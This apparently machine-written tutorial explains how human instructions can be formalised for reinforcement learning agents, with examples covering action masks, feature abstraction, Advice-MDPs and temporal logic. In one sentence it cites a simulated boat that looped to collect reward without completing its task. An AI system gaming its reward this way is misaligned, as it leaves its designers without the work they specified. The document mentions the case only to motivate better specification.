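# Formalising Human Instructions for Reinforcement Learning Agents

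## What it means to instruct a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns from rewards to make a sequence of decisions. It tries actions, observes the results and shifts toward those that earned reward, without being shown the right answers. A person only has to specify what counts as success, but the agent must then discover everything else by experiment, including things a bystander could have told it in a sentence. Instructing a learning agent means expressing such information as part of the mathematical problem that the agent solves.

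An instruction is a human statement of what the agent should do, avoid, attend to or ignore. The agent must follow it unless it is labelled "advice". The agent may overrule advice that conflicts with its own experience.

### A small world and its mathematics

In this example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a floor of 4 by 4 cells and can move up, down, left or right. It always moves in the direction it chooses, unless a wall blocks it, in which case it stays where it is. A key lies in the top-left corner, and the robot picks it up by stepping on it. The door is in the top-right corner. Entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). All other moves give no reward. A puddle covers the interior cell diagonally next to the start. The floor has one of three colours, chosen at random in each episode, and the colour has no effect on anything.

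Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the notation of Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, an MDP has five parts:

- *S*, the set of states. Here a state is a cell and a colour, so there are 16 × 3 = 48.
- *A*, the set of actions. Here there are four, which makes 48 × 4 = 192 state-action pairs (counting the door cell, where the episode is over and the choice no longer matters).
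- *T*, the transition probabilities Pr(s′ | s, a): how likely the agent is to land in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the grid these are all 0 or 1.
- *R*, the reward function, with R(s, a) the reward for taking a in s.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The grid meets this condition, but its state does not include whether the robot is carrying the key.

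A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing, and gives the probability π(s, a) of each action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each can expect and multiplies a reward that arrives k moves later by γ to the power k. The action value Q^π(s, a) is that expected total when the agent takes a in s and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

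The sum runs over the possible next states, and V^π(s′) is the expected total from s′ onward. With γ = 0.9, a robot at the start that heads straight for the door gets its reward on the sixth move, so its first move has the value 0.9⁵, about 0.59. If it bumps into the wall first and then goes straight to the door, the bump has the value 0.9⁶, about 0.53, so discounting makes the shorter route better.

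Three instructions go with this world: "never enter the puddle", "fetch the key before the door" and "ignore the floor colour". The reward function contains none of them. It makes all 20 shortest routes from the start to the door equally good, although 12 run through the puddle and only one passes the key. A robot that solves its MDP perfectly may therefore still do something its owner would object to.

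Sometimes the owner should have written a better reward function, but that is harder than it sounds. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points to known cases where high reward came with useless behaviour, such as a simulated boat that got stuck in a loop collecting reward and never completed its task. Taylor argues more broadly that people are involved from the beginning, because somebody has to choose the states, the actions and the reward before an agent can learn. On that view, an instruction is more of the same human input, in a form that people find easier to produce.

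### Learning by trial and error

If the agent knew T and R, it could compute the best policy without moving. Usually it knows neither. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state-action pair and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the update moves the old estimate toward the new one.

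Suppose all 192 entries start at zero and α = 0.5. During the first episode, every update before the last one is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so no entry changes. Then the robot enters the door, and one entry rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time the robot steps into the cell it entered the door from, the entry for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The learned values spread back from the door one move at a time. The robot uses different entries on a red floor than on a blue one, so it has to learn the same room three times, once for each colour.

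An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could settle on a poor route without discovering a better one, so it also has to explore. The usual method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate the rest of the time. In the first episode every estimate is zero, so a robot that breaks ties at random wanders. An exact calculation for this grid shows that the robot needs about 59 moves on average to reach a door six moves away, and enters the puddle between four and five times on the way.

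A simulator can easily run fifty-nine moves, but the number grows quickly as the task gets longer. In a corridor where one action takes the robot a step forward and the other sends it back to the beginning, blind guessing needs 2^(n+1) − 2 moves on average to get through n steps, which is 2,046 moves for ten steps and more than two million for twenty. *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Whitehead, 1991) proves a general version of this result for a restricted class of tasks, in which Q-learning with no initial bias can need a search time exponential in the depth of the state space. The paper also analyses two learners that get help, one from an outside critic and one from watching another agent. Their search time is at most linear in the number of states and, under good conditions, depends only on the length of the best path.

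The strength of this argument for outside help depends partly on how the problem is set up. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* contains a proof that uninformed Q-learning becomes tractable on goal-reaching tasks if the designer penalises every action or changes the starting values. With a penalty per move, any action the agent has already tried looks slightly worse than one it hasn't, so even a greedy agent keeps exploring. *Efficient Exploration*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Technion in Israel, makes a related distinction between undirected methods such as ε-greedy, which use only the current state and often converge slowly, and directed methods, which steer the agent towards interesting parts of the state space, such as the least-visited state.

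So where slow learning is the problem, better exploration is an alternative to instruction. It does not make learning safer, and may well make it more dangerous, since a robot that seeks out the cells it has visited least will seek out the puddle. Adding a penalty for the puddle does not solve this either. A robot that learns from a table discovers the penalty by getting wet, and with four sides to the puddle and three floor colours, it has twelve separate entries to correct. Even afterwards, each time an ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 stands beside the puddle, it has a 1 in 40 chance of stepping in. This hardly matters in a simulation but can matter on a physical machine. Najar and Chetouani name both slow convergence and dangerous situations during exploration as limits on autonomous learning in real-world settings.

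### Telling, showing and judging

People can help a learner in several ways, and researchers name them inconsistently. Najar and Chetouani found "advice" used for constraints, suggested actions, preferences, praise and even demonstrations. They define advice broadly, as any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without executing the task, so praise counts as advice although it is not an instruction. The table applies their categories to the grid.

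| Signal | When it comes | In the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | while the teacher performs the task | a person steers the robot up the left wall to the key, then along the top to the door |
| Evaluative feedback | after an action | "bad", once the robot is in the puddle |
| Corrective feedback | after an action | "you should have gone up" |
| Guidance | before an action | "up or down from here" |
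| Contextual instruction | before an action | "go up now" |
| General instruction or constraint | before learning starts | "never enter the puddle" |

A demonstration carries a lot of information and gives the teacher full control over what the robot does, but it doesn't show the reason for the actions. The steered route up the left wall fits "avoid the puddle", "fetch the key" and "stay close to walls" equally well. Demonstrating also demands more of the teacher than instructing does, because the teacher must attend to the whole task and be physically able to carry it out. Najar and Chetouani mention people with limited autonomy, who may be able to speak but not to move a robot's arm. An instructed robot stays in control of its own actions, so there is always a further question about what makes it comply.

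Praise and blame have the opposite weakness. They are easy to give, often with one button for good and another for bad, but they arrive late. "Bad" in the puddle comes after the damage, and the robot must still work out which other move would have been right. Teachers seem to find this restrictive. In experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal that Najar and Chetouani review, people who could give only feedback began using it to steer the agent's future actions, which violated the learner's assumptions about what the signal meant. Performance improved significantly when teachers could give guidance through a separate channel.

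Instructions differ in how much they depend on context. A general instruction states the condition under which it applies, so it needs no further context and a person can write it down before learning begins. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) trained simulated soccer players to keep the ball away from opponents. In some runs, they gave the players a general instruction: hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres. Over five training runs with the rule and five without, the players with the rule consistently kept the ball longer. They did not learn any faster, which surprised the researchers and suggests that better performance and faster learning are separate effects.

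A contextual instruction such as "go up now" omits the condition under which it applies. The learner has to infer that condition from its current state, and may get it wrong. "Go up now" could apply to this cell, to every cell next to the puddle, or to this cell only when the floor is red. A general rule states its condition, but writing one requires knowing the task, the environment and what the robot can sense, and the rule has to cover situations that haven't come up yet. Contextual instructions are easier to produce and let the teacher respond to changes, but the teacher has to be present and react quickly enough. All three of the grid's instructions are general.

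### From the advice taker to advice-taking learners

The idea of improving a program by talking to it is older than reinforcement learning in its current form. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed an "advice taker", a program that would reason over sentences in a formal language and that people could improve "merely by making statements to it". McCarthy objected that the learning programs of the time could change only in ways their programmers had anticipated. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but it could not discover an abstract principle of play. McCarthy concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

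McCarthy also observed that people instruct machines mostly with imperatives in a fixed order, but instruct each other mostly with declarative sentences about the situation, plus a few imperatives about what they want. Imperatives are faster to carry out and require no prior knowledge. Declaratives can draw on what the listener already knows, and they depend much less on their order or the listener's current state, so afterthoughts are easy to add. The grid's instructions are grammatically imperative but work more like declaratives. "Ignore the floor colour" effectively means that colour has no effect, and the speaker doesn't need to know anything about the numbers in the robot's table.

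In the early 1980s Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and Jack Mostow turned the proposal into a procedure, and the first working advice-taking system played a card game from constraints written in the programming language LISP. Their scheme has five steps, which "never enter the puddle" can illustrate:

1. Request or receive the advice. The owner says the sentence.
2. Convert it into an internal representation, say a formula stating that the robot is never at a puddle.
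3. Make it usable, which they called operationalisation. The robot can't act on "never at a puddle" until it knows which cell is the puddle and which moves lead there.
4. Integrate it with what the agent already knows. *Automated Advice Taking*, a page of course notes from Cardiff University, warns of redundancy and contradiction at this point; a second instruction might send the robot through the same cell.
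5. Judge its value. If the puddle lay across the only way to the door, obedience would mean never finishing, and somebody should find that out.

The last step makes the procedure a loop. RAND's *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement* describes how undesirable behaviour after advice leads to a search for the faulty piece of knowledge, which is then repaired.

Reinforcement learning offered a way to automate that repair, because a learner that keeps collecting rewards keeps testing what people have told it. Clouse and Utgoff (1992), in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner whose teacher could suggest actions in real time. According to Najar and Chetouani, the algorithm then positively reinforced the suggested action. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let an observer watch a Q-learning agent and write short programs for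 it at any time. Their system inserted each program into the neural network that held the agent's action values, and further learning refined it. Good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward at any stage of training, and later advice could add to them. Further learning could override any advice, whether mistaken or correct. Losing correct advice is acceptable when it is a tip about tactics, but much less so when it is a rule about safety.

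### Where an instruction can enter

Najar and Chetouani classify later methods by the stage of learning that the human input changes. In reward shaping, the designer adds reward when the agent follows the instruction or subtracts reward when the agent breaks it, such as a penalty of 1 whenever the robot enters the puddle. In value shaping, the designer changes the action values, so that moves into the puddle have low values before the robot has tried any. In policy shaping, the instruction changes how likely the agent is to choose each action. In decision biasing, the instruction narrows or replaces a single choice as the agent acts, without changing the reward, values or policy.

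The same instruction can have different effects depending on where it enters the learning process. A robot that loses 1 for entering the puddle may still go in to reach a larger reward on the other side, whereas a robot that cannot select the move stays out, though it may not learn why. Some instructions fit none of the four stages. "Ignore the floor colour" changes the set of states before learning starts and cuts the table from 192 entries to 64. "Fetch the key before the door" depends on whether the robot has the key, which the grid's state does not record. Two robots on the same cell and floor colour, one with the key and one without, are therefore in the same state, and no reward, value or policy defined on those 48 states can treat them differently.

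## Writing instructions about single actions, states and features

"Never enter the puddle" limits what the robot may do in a few cells, and "ignore the floor colour" limits what it considers when choosing an action. A person can write down both instructions by looking at one state at a time. "Fetch the key before the door" concerns the order of events, so it needs an automaton, which keeps track of what has already happened.

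### Fixing an action or dropping a feature

Pradyot and colleagues (2012), in *Instructing a Reinforcement Learner*, proposed a notation that covers instructions about actions and instructions about features. They write the policy as

π(s, a) = G(Φ(s), a)

The function Φ takes the full state and returns the version of it that the agent uses. G takes this version and an action, and returns the probability of choosing that action. An instruction can change either function.

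A π-instruction names the action to take in a state, written I_π(s) = a. It sets π(s, a) to 1, and since the action probabilities in a state add up to 1, every other action gets 0. In the paper's example, a robot on a farm has a puddle in front of it, and a person tells it to jump.

A Φ-instruction specifies which features matter. Let D be the full set of features and D′ the subset to keep. Then Φ(s) is the projection of s onto D′, which is the list of values s has for the features in D′. For "ignore the ball's colour", D′ is D without the ball's colour. In the grid, D contains the column, the row and the floor colour. Dropping the floor colour turns (column 2, row 1, red) into (column 2, row 1), so three states that differ only in floor colour become one.

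A ban doesn't quite fit either type. In the cell to the left of the puddle, "never enter the puddle" rules out moving right but leaves three other moves open, while a π-instruction would pick one move. The notation can still express the ban by setting π(s, right) to 0 and letting the learner divide the probability among the remaining actions. Researchers call a list of the permitted actions in each state an action mask.

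Applying both instructions to the grid gives these counts:

| Step | State-action pairs left |
|---|---|
| Full problem: 16 cells, 3 colours, 4 actions | 192 |
| Ignore the floor colour | 64 |
| Remove the 4 moves that enter the puddle | 60 |
| Drop the 4 moves that start in the puddle, which the robot can no longer reach | 56 |

Most of the reduction comes from ignoring the colour, but the counts don't measure how each instruction helps the robot. In the first episode, when the robot still wanders at random, the ban keeps it out of the puddle entirely but shortens its average search for the door only from about 59 moves to about 55. Ignoring the colour helps only from the second episode on, when the robot can apply what it learned with one colour to another.

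A person can impose either instruction without changing the learning algorithm. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that sits between the agent and its environment. The program can give the agent Φ(s) instead of the state s, and can block individual actions. In the paper's example, a person lets an agent on a grid move to one neighbouring cell but stops it from moving into lava.

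### Carrying an instruction over to other states

A π-instruction covers a single state, so a person would have to give one in every state to instruct a whole task. Pradyot and colleagues therefore let the agent generalise. The agent stores each instructed action with the state in which it was given. In other states, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds the three most similar stored states and suggests the most common action among them.

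At each decision the agent goes through these steps:

1. If the instructor gives an instruction now, carry it out and store it.
2. If not, check two confidence scores. The classifier's score is 1/d², where d is the distance to the nearest stored state with the suggested action. The Q-learner's score is high when its estimate for its preferred action has stopped fluctuating.
3. If the classifier's score is above one threshold and the Q-learner's is below another, take the classifier's suggestion. Otherwise take the action with the highest Q value.
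4. Update the Q value of whatever action was taken.

Early in training, all the Q-learner's estimates are uncertain, so the agent follows the classifier wherever a stored instruction is close enough. As the Q values settle, the agent shifts to relying on its own experience.

This works better when similar states call for similar actions. Suppose that, in the grid, a person says "go up" in the cell to the left of the puddle, which is good advice there. The cell below the puddle is diagonally adjacent, at a distance of √2. If the classifier copies the instruction to that cell, the robot goes up into the puddle. The diagonal cell scores 1/2 and directly adjacent cells score 1, so a threshold between those values would prevent this by limiting copying to direct neighbours. But Pradyot and colleagues note that both thresholds need tuning.

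The method was tested on a simulated transport task in which an agent had to move an object along a 15-foot path with a slope in the middle. The object was a sphere, cube or cylinder weighing up to 15 pounds, and the agent could carry it in one arm, carry it in two arms or push it. Each of these was an "option", an action that runs for several time steps, here for up to five feet. Carrying in one arm was fastest but riskiest, because the agent could drop the object, especially a heavy one or on the slope. The agent lost 1 point at a time until it finished, so faster was better. At random moments an instructor told it the best option for the current state, and after a fixed number of episodes the instructions stopped.

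The instructed agent converged after about 2,000 episodes. Standard Q-learning followed the same instructions but took more than 10,000 to reach similar performance, so the difference is due to the classifier's generalisation and not to the instructed moves. A standard Q-learner that has learned to move a 10-pound sphere has to start again with a 9-pound one, while the classifier treats the two as similar.

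However, generalisation alone wasn't enough. An agent that relied only on the classifier did worse than the combination. Two standard ways of generalising the Q values, a neural network and tile coding (which groups nearby states into overlapping tiles), learned more slowly than the plain table. The task suits the method well because a small change in weight rarely changes the best option and the instructor was always right. But on the grid the best move can change from one cell to the next, and an ordinary person giving the orders would not always be right.

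The algorithm also does not match the definition. Pradyot and colleagues reserve the word "instruction" for advice that is "inviolate", meaning that the learner cannot override it. Yet in step 3 a confident Q-learner overrides the classifier, which they justify by saying that the generalisation may be wrong or the instructor faulty. The agent can even overrule an instruction in the state where it was given, because if the instructor is silent on a later visit, the stored pair is only one input to the classifier and a settled Q value takes precedence. The original command is binding only at the moment it is given, and everything the agent derives from it works as advice. This is reasonable for choosing how to carry a box but would be a poor way to keep a robot out of a puddle.

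### Telling the agent where to look

To test Φ-instructions, Pradyot and colleagues used a game in which an agent has to collect a diamond from a room and leave. Eight adversaries move around the room. One, the "delayer", chases the agent and slows it down. Another, the "retriever", starts chasing once the agent has the diamond and returns the diamond to its original place if it catches the agent. The other six wander at random and get in the way. Different adversaries take the two chasing roles in each episode, and the agent can't see which ones.

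The full state records nine positions (the agent's and the eight adversaries') and whether the agent has the diamond. A Φ-instruction identified the two adversaries that matter, the delayer and the retriever, which cuts the nine positions to three. If the room had 100 cells, that would reduce the number of states from 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 million. Because the reduced state records "the delayer's position" and not "adversary 5's position", what the agent learned in one episode carried over to the next, even though different adversaries then had those roles.

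In episodes without an instruction, the agent had to identify the pair on its own. It kept a likelihood for each of the 64 (8 × 8) candidate projections and updated these likelihoods by comparing the adversaries' movements with those expected of a delayer and a retriever.

The comparison method, Deictic Option Schemas, learned a policy in a small training version of the game over 60,000 episodes and then applied it to the full game. The instructed agent played the full game from the start. *Beyond Rewards* (Pradyot, 2012), a master's thesis that describes the experiment more fully, reports that this agent received instructions in 60,000 of its 120,000 episodes, chosen at random. The instructed agent finished in fewer steps, and it also did better in test episodes without instructions, where it had to work out the roles for itself. The comparison method did worse after moving to the full game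 because the obstacles and the adversaries' habits differed from those in training. The experiment therefore partly measures the benefit of learning in the full game, as well as the benefit of the instructions.

The agent could also learn from patterns in the instructions. In one variant, only adversaries that chased less persistently could become the delayer. Once the agent had inferred this from past instructions, it needed nearly half as many updates to find the delayer without help. Pradyot warns that when instructions are scarce, the agent may infer a false pattern, which slows its learning.

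In these experiments the agent knew which type of instruction it was receiving, but people are less clear. Pradyot's thesis also describes a sorting task in which a person teaches by pointing at objects and baskets. The robot can read a pointing gesture as a π-instruction ("go to that object") or as a Φ-instruction ("attend to that object's features"). After six episodes of instruction, a learner that always chose the Φ reading got stuck at around 40 steps per task, while the π reading worked much better. A learner that built both models and followed the more confident one finished in 13 steps, where 11 would have been enough. It still followed the inferior model nearly 20% of the time, so the more confident model was not always the better one.

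Many useful instructions combine an action with the features that justify it. Pradyot gives the example of "search in the black cupboard", which the framework could not handle. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) later represented advice in a similar way, by pairing preferred actions with the facts about the state that make them appropriate. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the advice might pair "move up" with "oxygen is low". The agent then applies the advice whenever oxygen is low, regardless of where the divers are or which way the submarine is facing.

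In a simplified version of Seaquest, their agent asked for advice at most five times, in the states where it was least certain. After training, the researchers checked its policy against a set of sensible rules written by GPT-5. The policy satisfied 21% of the rules without advice, 44% when the advice named only actions, and 75% when the advice also named the relevant facts. Average return after 300,000 training steps was 40 with actions only and 110 with the facts as well. The list of facts only determines where the advice applies. It doesn't hide the rest of the state from the learner, as a Φ-instruction does, so leaving out an important fact makes the advice too broad but doesn't prevent the agent from learning better. The agent could also depart from the advice.

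### When a feature is safe to ignore

A Φ-instruction makes a claim about the world, namely that states differing only in the dropped features call for the same behaviour. There is an exact condition under which this is true. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) states it for problems with a fixed number of steps. For every action, all the states that the projection merges must have:

- the same immediate reward (or cost), and the same final one if the episode ends there;
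- the same probability of moving into each merged group: the sum of Pr(s′ | s, a) over all the states s′ in the group.

The proof works backwards from the end. At the last step, merged states have equal values because their final rewards are equal. Suppose they also have equal values with k steps left. With k + 1 steps left, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it leads to. Both depend only on the merged group, so every state in the group has the same best action. The best policy for the small problem is therefore also a best policy for the large one.

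The grid meets the condition. Moving right from a given cell leads to the same cell with the same reward on every floor, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring the colour. But the condition has to hold for every state and action, including those that never occur under the robot's current policy. A person who has watched the robot take its usual route on red and blue floors has checked only a small share of these cases.

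The agent can't easily check it either. Jong and Stone point out in slides on state abstraction that comparing one-step outcomes in this way requires the true model of the environment, which a learner doesn't have. They add that discovering such structure is harder than learning a policy. This makes it valuable for a person to supply the structure, but also means a mistake can go unnoticed.

Suppose the door was in the top-left corner on red floors and in the bottom-right corner on the other two colours. A robot that saw the colour would reach the door in three moves every time. A robot that ignored it would do best to try the bottom-right corner first, which would take three moves and work two times out of three. Otherwise it would have to cross the whole grid, for a total of nine moves. It would average five moves, and more training would not improve that. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian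 States* (2026) proves more generally that leaving out even one necessary variable can strictly lower the best achievable value. The proof uses a similar construction, in which a hidden variable determines which of two actions is right and the agent has to choose the same one in both cases.

*A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability* (2025) demonstrates the effect in a 2 × 2 grid with a hidden "mode" that is either 0 or 1. The mode never affected where the agent's moves took it. After 1,000 episodes of training, Q-learning without access to the mode averaged a reward of 9.79 per episode when the mode did not affect the best action, and 7.06 when it did. A person watching the agent move in the second case would have had no sign that the mode mattered.

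Dropping a feature can also make the reduced problem depend on history. Suppose the door only opens for a robot carrying the key, and the state records whether the robot has it. If the owner tells the robot to ignore that feature, entering the door cell sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, depending on whether the robot passed through the top-left corner earlier. The next state no longer depends only on the current one, so the reduced problem isn't an MDP. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through an example in which merging two states has this effect on both transitions and rewards.

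Small errors are less serious. In the diamond game, the six harmless adversaries could block the agent's path, so ignoring them was slightly wrong, but the agent still did well. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) analyses algorithms that explore "optimistically", by favouring actions whose effects are uncertain. With these algorithms, merging states imperfectly worsens the agent's performance by an amount that depends on the size of the error, which is unknown to the agent.

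Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) tested how well people choose what to merge. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, they asked 16 graduate students in computer science to simplify the state of a small soccer game with about 41,000 state-action pairs. The students knew some reinforcement learning, had 45 minutes and could test their designs as often as they liked. Only three of the 16 designs beat plain Q-learning on average during training, and none beat it at the end. The simplified agents finished with an average win rate of 47.7%, against 72.5% for plain Q-learning.

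The students could write any mapping they wanted, not just drop features, so this tests Φ-instructions only indirectly. The final scores are still worrying, because an agent with a smaller table should learn faster, and one that ends up 25 points behind has probably lost distinctions it needed. The same students did much better when they could declare states similar without merging their table entries. Each experience then also updated the values of similar states, but less strongly. Thirteen of the 16 designs matched or beat plain Q-learning at the end. "Treat these colours as roughly alike" may therefore be a safer instruction than "ignore the colour", unless the speaker is sure the colour doesn't matter.

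### Ranking instructions by importance

A person with several instructions usually cares about some more than others. Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2019), in *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising*, built this into a model they call an Advice-MDP. It keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP and replaces the reward function with five kinds of input from an operator:

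- forbidden actions, listed separately for each state
- goal states
- forbidden states
- desired states
- undesired states

They call all five "advice", although the first is strictly binding. The planner applies them in a fixed order of priority, first discarding every policy that uses a forbidden action. Among the rest, it looks for the best compromise between reaching goals and avoiding forbidden states. Desired and undesired states matter only when the remaining policies are equally good on that compromise.

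Forbidding a state is thus weaker than forbidding an action. Forbidden states are on the same level as the goals, and the robot may enter one if there is no other way to reach the goal. To keep the robot out of the puddle entirely, the owner has to forbid the four moves that lead into it instead of marking it as a forbidden state. This works only because moves in the grid always take the robot to the intended cell. On a slippery floor, a permitted move could also end in the puddle, and preventing that requires computing which actions risk harm later.

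An alternative to priorities is a single reward that gives each kind of state a weight. Suppose the door is worth 1, the puddle −1, each desired cell 1 and each undesired cell −1. The owner marks the left column above the start as desired and the bottom row to the right of the start as undesired. A wall crosses the left column just above the second cell. The quickest dry route goes along the bottom through two undesired cells, for a total of 1 − 2 = −1. A route through the second cell of the left column and then the puddle scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The wet route scores higher because the desired cell offsets the puddle and the route avoids the undesired cells.

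An Advice-MDP keeps separate totals for goal, forbidden, desired and undesired states, in that order. The dry route scores (1, 0, 0, −2) and the wet route scores (1, −1, 1, 0). The goal and forbidden totals are compared first, and the dry route wins on those, so the desired cell on the wet route doesn't affect the result.

A heavier penalty for the puddle would fix this case. When moves are certain and limited in number, some penalty is always large enough, but someone has to recalculate it if the limit goes up. Choosing a penalty is harder when moves are uncertain. At a penalty of 10, a route with a 1% chance of ending in the puddle loses only 0.1 on average, which a single desired cell more than outweighs. Vanhée and colleagues also point out that harm often doesn't add up evenly. Losing three of a robot's wheels is much more than three times as bad as losing one. A single reward can express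 this only if the state also records how many wheels are gone, and every such addition multiplies the number of states. They also argue that operators find it easier to mark areas and adjust a slider than to reason about numerical rewards.

Strict priorities also have a drawback. If two routes differ even slightly in their risk of entering a forbidden state, and are otherwise equal at that priority level, the agent takes the safer one regardless of how many undesired cells it crosses. Whether that is right depends on what the operator meant by "forbidden".

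To choose an action, the planner calculates each action's "regret" for each of the four totals. The regret is how far the action falls short of the best possible result on that total alone, divided by the range of results that the available actions offer. If the robot cannot influence a total, the regret for that total is zero. The planner adds the regrets for goals and forbidden states, picks the action with the lowest sum, and uses the regrets for desired and undesired states to break ties. The method is approximate because exact methods take exponential time. In the reported experiments, it always found an optimal policy when the robot could avoid the forbidden and undesired states.

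All of this is planning rather than learning by trying actions. The transition probabilities are known from the start, and the algorithm calculates a policy by working backwards from the end, much like the proof about merging states. The method is therefore unsuitable for an agent that doesn't know its environment, though the operator's inputs and their order of priority would make sense for a learner too.

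Vanhée and colleagues used it for small, sturdy reconnaissance robots that their industrial partner was already operating by remote control. The robot builds a map with a laser, and the operator draws goals and coloured zones on the map using a wrist-mounted tablet. The software divides the map into a 400 by 400 grid of hexagons and plans a route within two seconds. The operator can approve the route or turn off the approval step. The robot's cameras might not be able to distinguish a puddle of water from a puddle of acid in a chemical plant, but an operator may know which it is and can mark it on the map with one stroke.

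In one test the robot had to get past a virtual hole that was missing from its map:

| Method | Mission time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-MDP | 43.4 s | 8.1 s |
| Remote control | 27.2 s | 27.2 s |
| Operator rejects bad routes until one is acceptable | 75.2 s | 34.9 s |
| Learning, with the operator checking each action | 316.7 s | 472.7 s (training) |
| Planning without an operator | robot falls in | 0 s |

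The researchers report 20 repetitions in the text and 12 in the table. Drawing the hole a single time took the operator less than a third as long as driving the robot, and the mark stays on the map for later missions. The comparison with learning is less informative because the learner, which used a technique from Abel and colleagues, asked the operator before every action, 123 times in all. Much of the demand on the operator comes from that choice, and a learner given the same ban before it started would not have needed to ask about the hole.

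### Impossible and conflicting instructions

Bans can combine in ways their author didn't foresee. Suppose the owner of the grid robot says "never enter a cell next to the puddle". Both of the start's neighbours are next to the puddle, so the only moves left there are the two that bump into a wall. The robot can obey the ban forever, but it will never reach the door. If the owner then adds "don't bump into walls", the robot has no permitted action.

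Pradyot and colleagues assume that every state has at least one available action. Their π-instructions can't break this assumption, because each names an action the state allows, but bans can break it. In an Advice-MDP, the permitted policies are those that never choose a forbidden action in any state, reachable or not, so if a single state has no permitted action, no policy qualifies. On the grid, someone who has already forbidden the four moves into the puddle could cause this by adding "never move while in the puddle".

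With a map, both problems are easy to find before the robot sets off. One follows every permitted move from the robot's first cell and checks that each cell reached has an action left and that the door can be reached. Under the original ban, the robot can reach 15 cells, including the key and the door, and the shortest route is still six moves. A learner without a map can't run this check and may discover that the goal is unreachable only by failing to reach it. An owner who suspects that a ban is too strict can instead mark the cells as forbidden or undesired states, so that the robot enters them only when it has to.

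Instructions can also contradict each other directly. "Go up" and "go right" in the same state would each need a probability of 1, so no policy satisfies both. A conflict between a π-instruction and a Φ-instruction is less obvious. If the owner says "ignore the floor colour" and later "on red floors, start by going up; on blue floors, start by going right", the robot can't obey the second because the first has removed the information it depends on. Φ(s) is the same for red and blue floors, so G has to return the same probabilities for both.

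Each system needs a rule for handling contradictory instructions. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), a method for spoken instructions, new advice overwrites earlier advice that contradicts it. This works when a person is correcting a mistake or reacting to a change, but it is risky for standing rules, since a hasty "go right now" beside the puddle would cancel the ban. The method of Pradyot and colleagues stores contradictory instructions in the same set of examples, and the classifier's vote decides between them. An Advice-MDP ranks instructions by type, so the ban overrides any goal or preference, regardless of which instruction came last. However, it doesn't rank bans against each other, so two incompatible bans leave the planner with no options. None of these rules takes into account which instructor is more likely to be right, which requires a model of the instructor's reliability.

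## Writing instructions about order, history and time

No rule about single states can fully express "fetch the key before the door", because the grid's state doesn't record whether the robot has the key. Suppose the robot is on the top row, one cell to the left of the door. An action mask must either permit the move to the right, which lets the robot through the door without the key, or block it, which also stops a robot that has the key.

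In some layouts, a fixed route avoids this problem. From its usual start, a robot that always goes up the left wall and then along the top picks up the key on the way, with one fixed move per cell. If the robot starts next to the door, its quickest route is two moves left to the key and three moves back, but this requires going left and later right in the same cell. With one fixed move per cell, it must return along the row below, which takes seven moves in total instead of five.

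The owner wants to give the robot a reward of 1 for entering the door with the key and 0 for entering without it, so the reward depends on the history. Researchers call such a problem a non-Markovian reward decision process, and Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do It for HER* that classical reinforcement learning methods do not apply to it directly. The usual solution is to add just enough memory to the state. A programmer could do this by hand for a single key, but for longer instructions it is safer to write the instruction in a formal language and let software compute what the robot has to remember.

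### Labels and temporal logic

A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of plain facts that hold there. In the grid, L gives {key} for the top-left cell, {door} for the top-right cell, {puddle} for the puddle and the empty set everywhere else. The walk up the left wall and along the top becomes a sequence of seven labels: three empty sets, {key}, two more empty sets and {door}. Formulas refer only to this sequence, called a trace, so they don't depend on coordinates or sensor readings.

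The most common language for such formulas is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It has the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), plus operators that refer to later steps:

| Operator | True when | In the grid |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next step | X key: the robot's next cell has the key |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step | F door: the robot reaches the door at some point |
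| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬puddle: the robot never enters the puddle |
| p U q ("until") | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | ¬door U key: no door until the key |

Only X and U are basic. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F ¬p.

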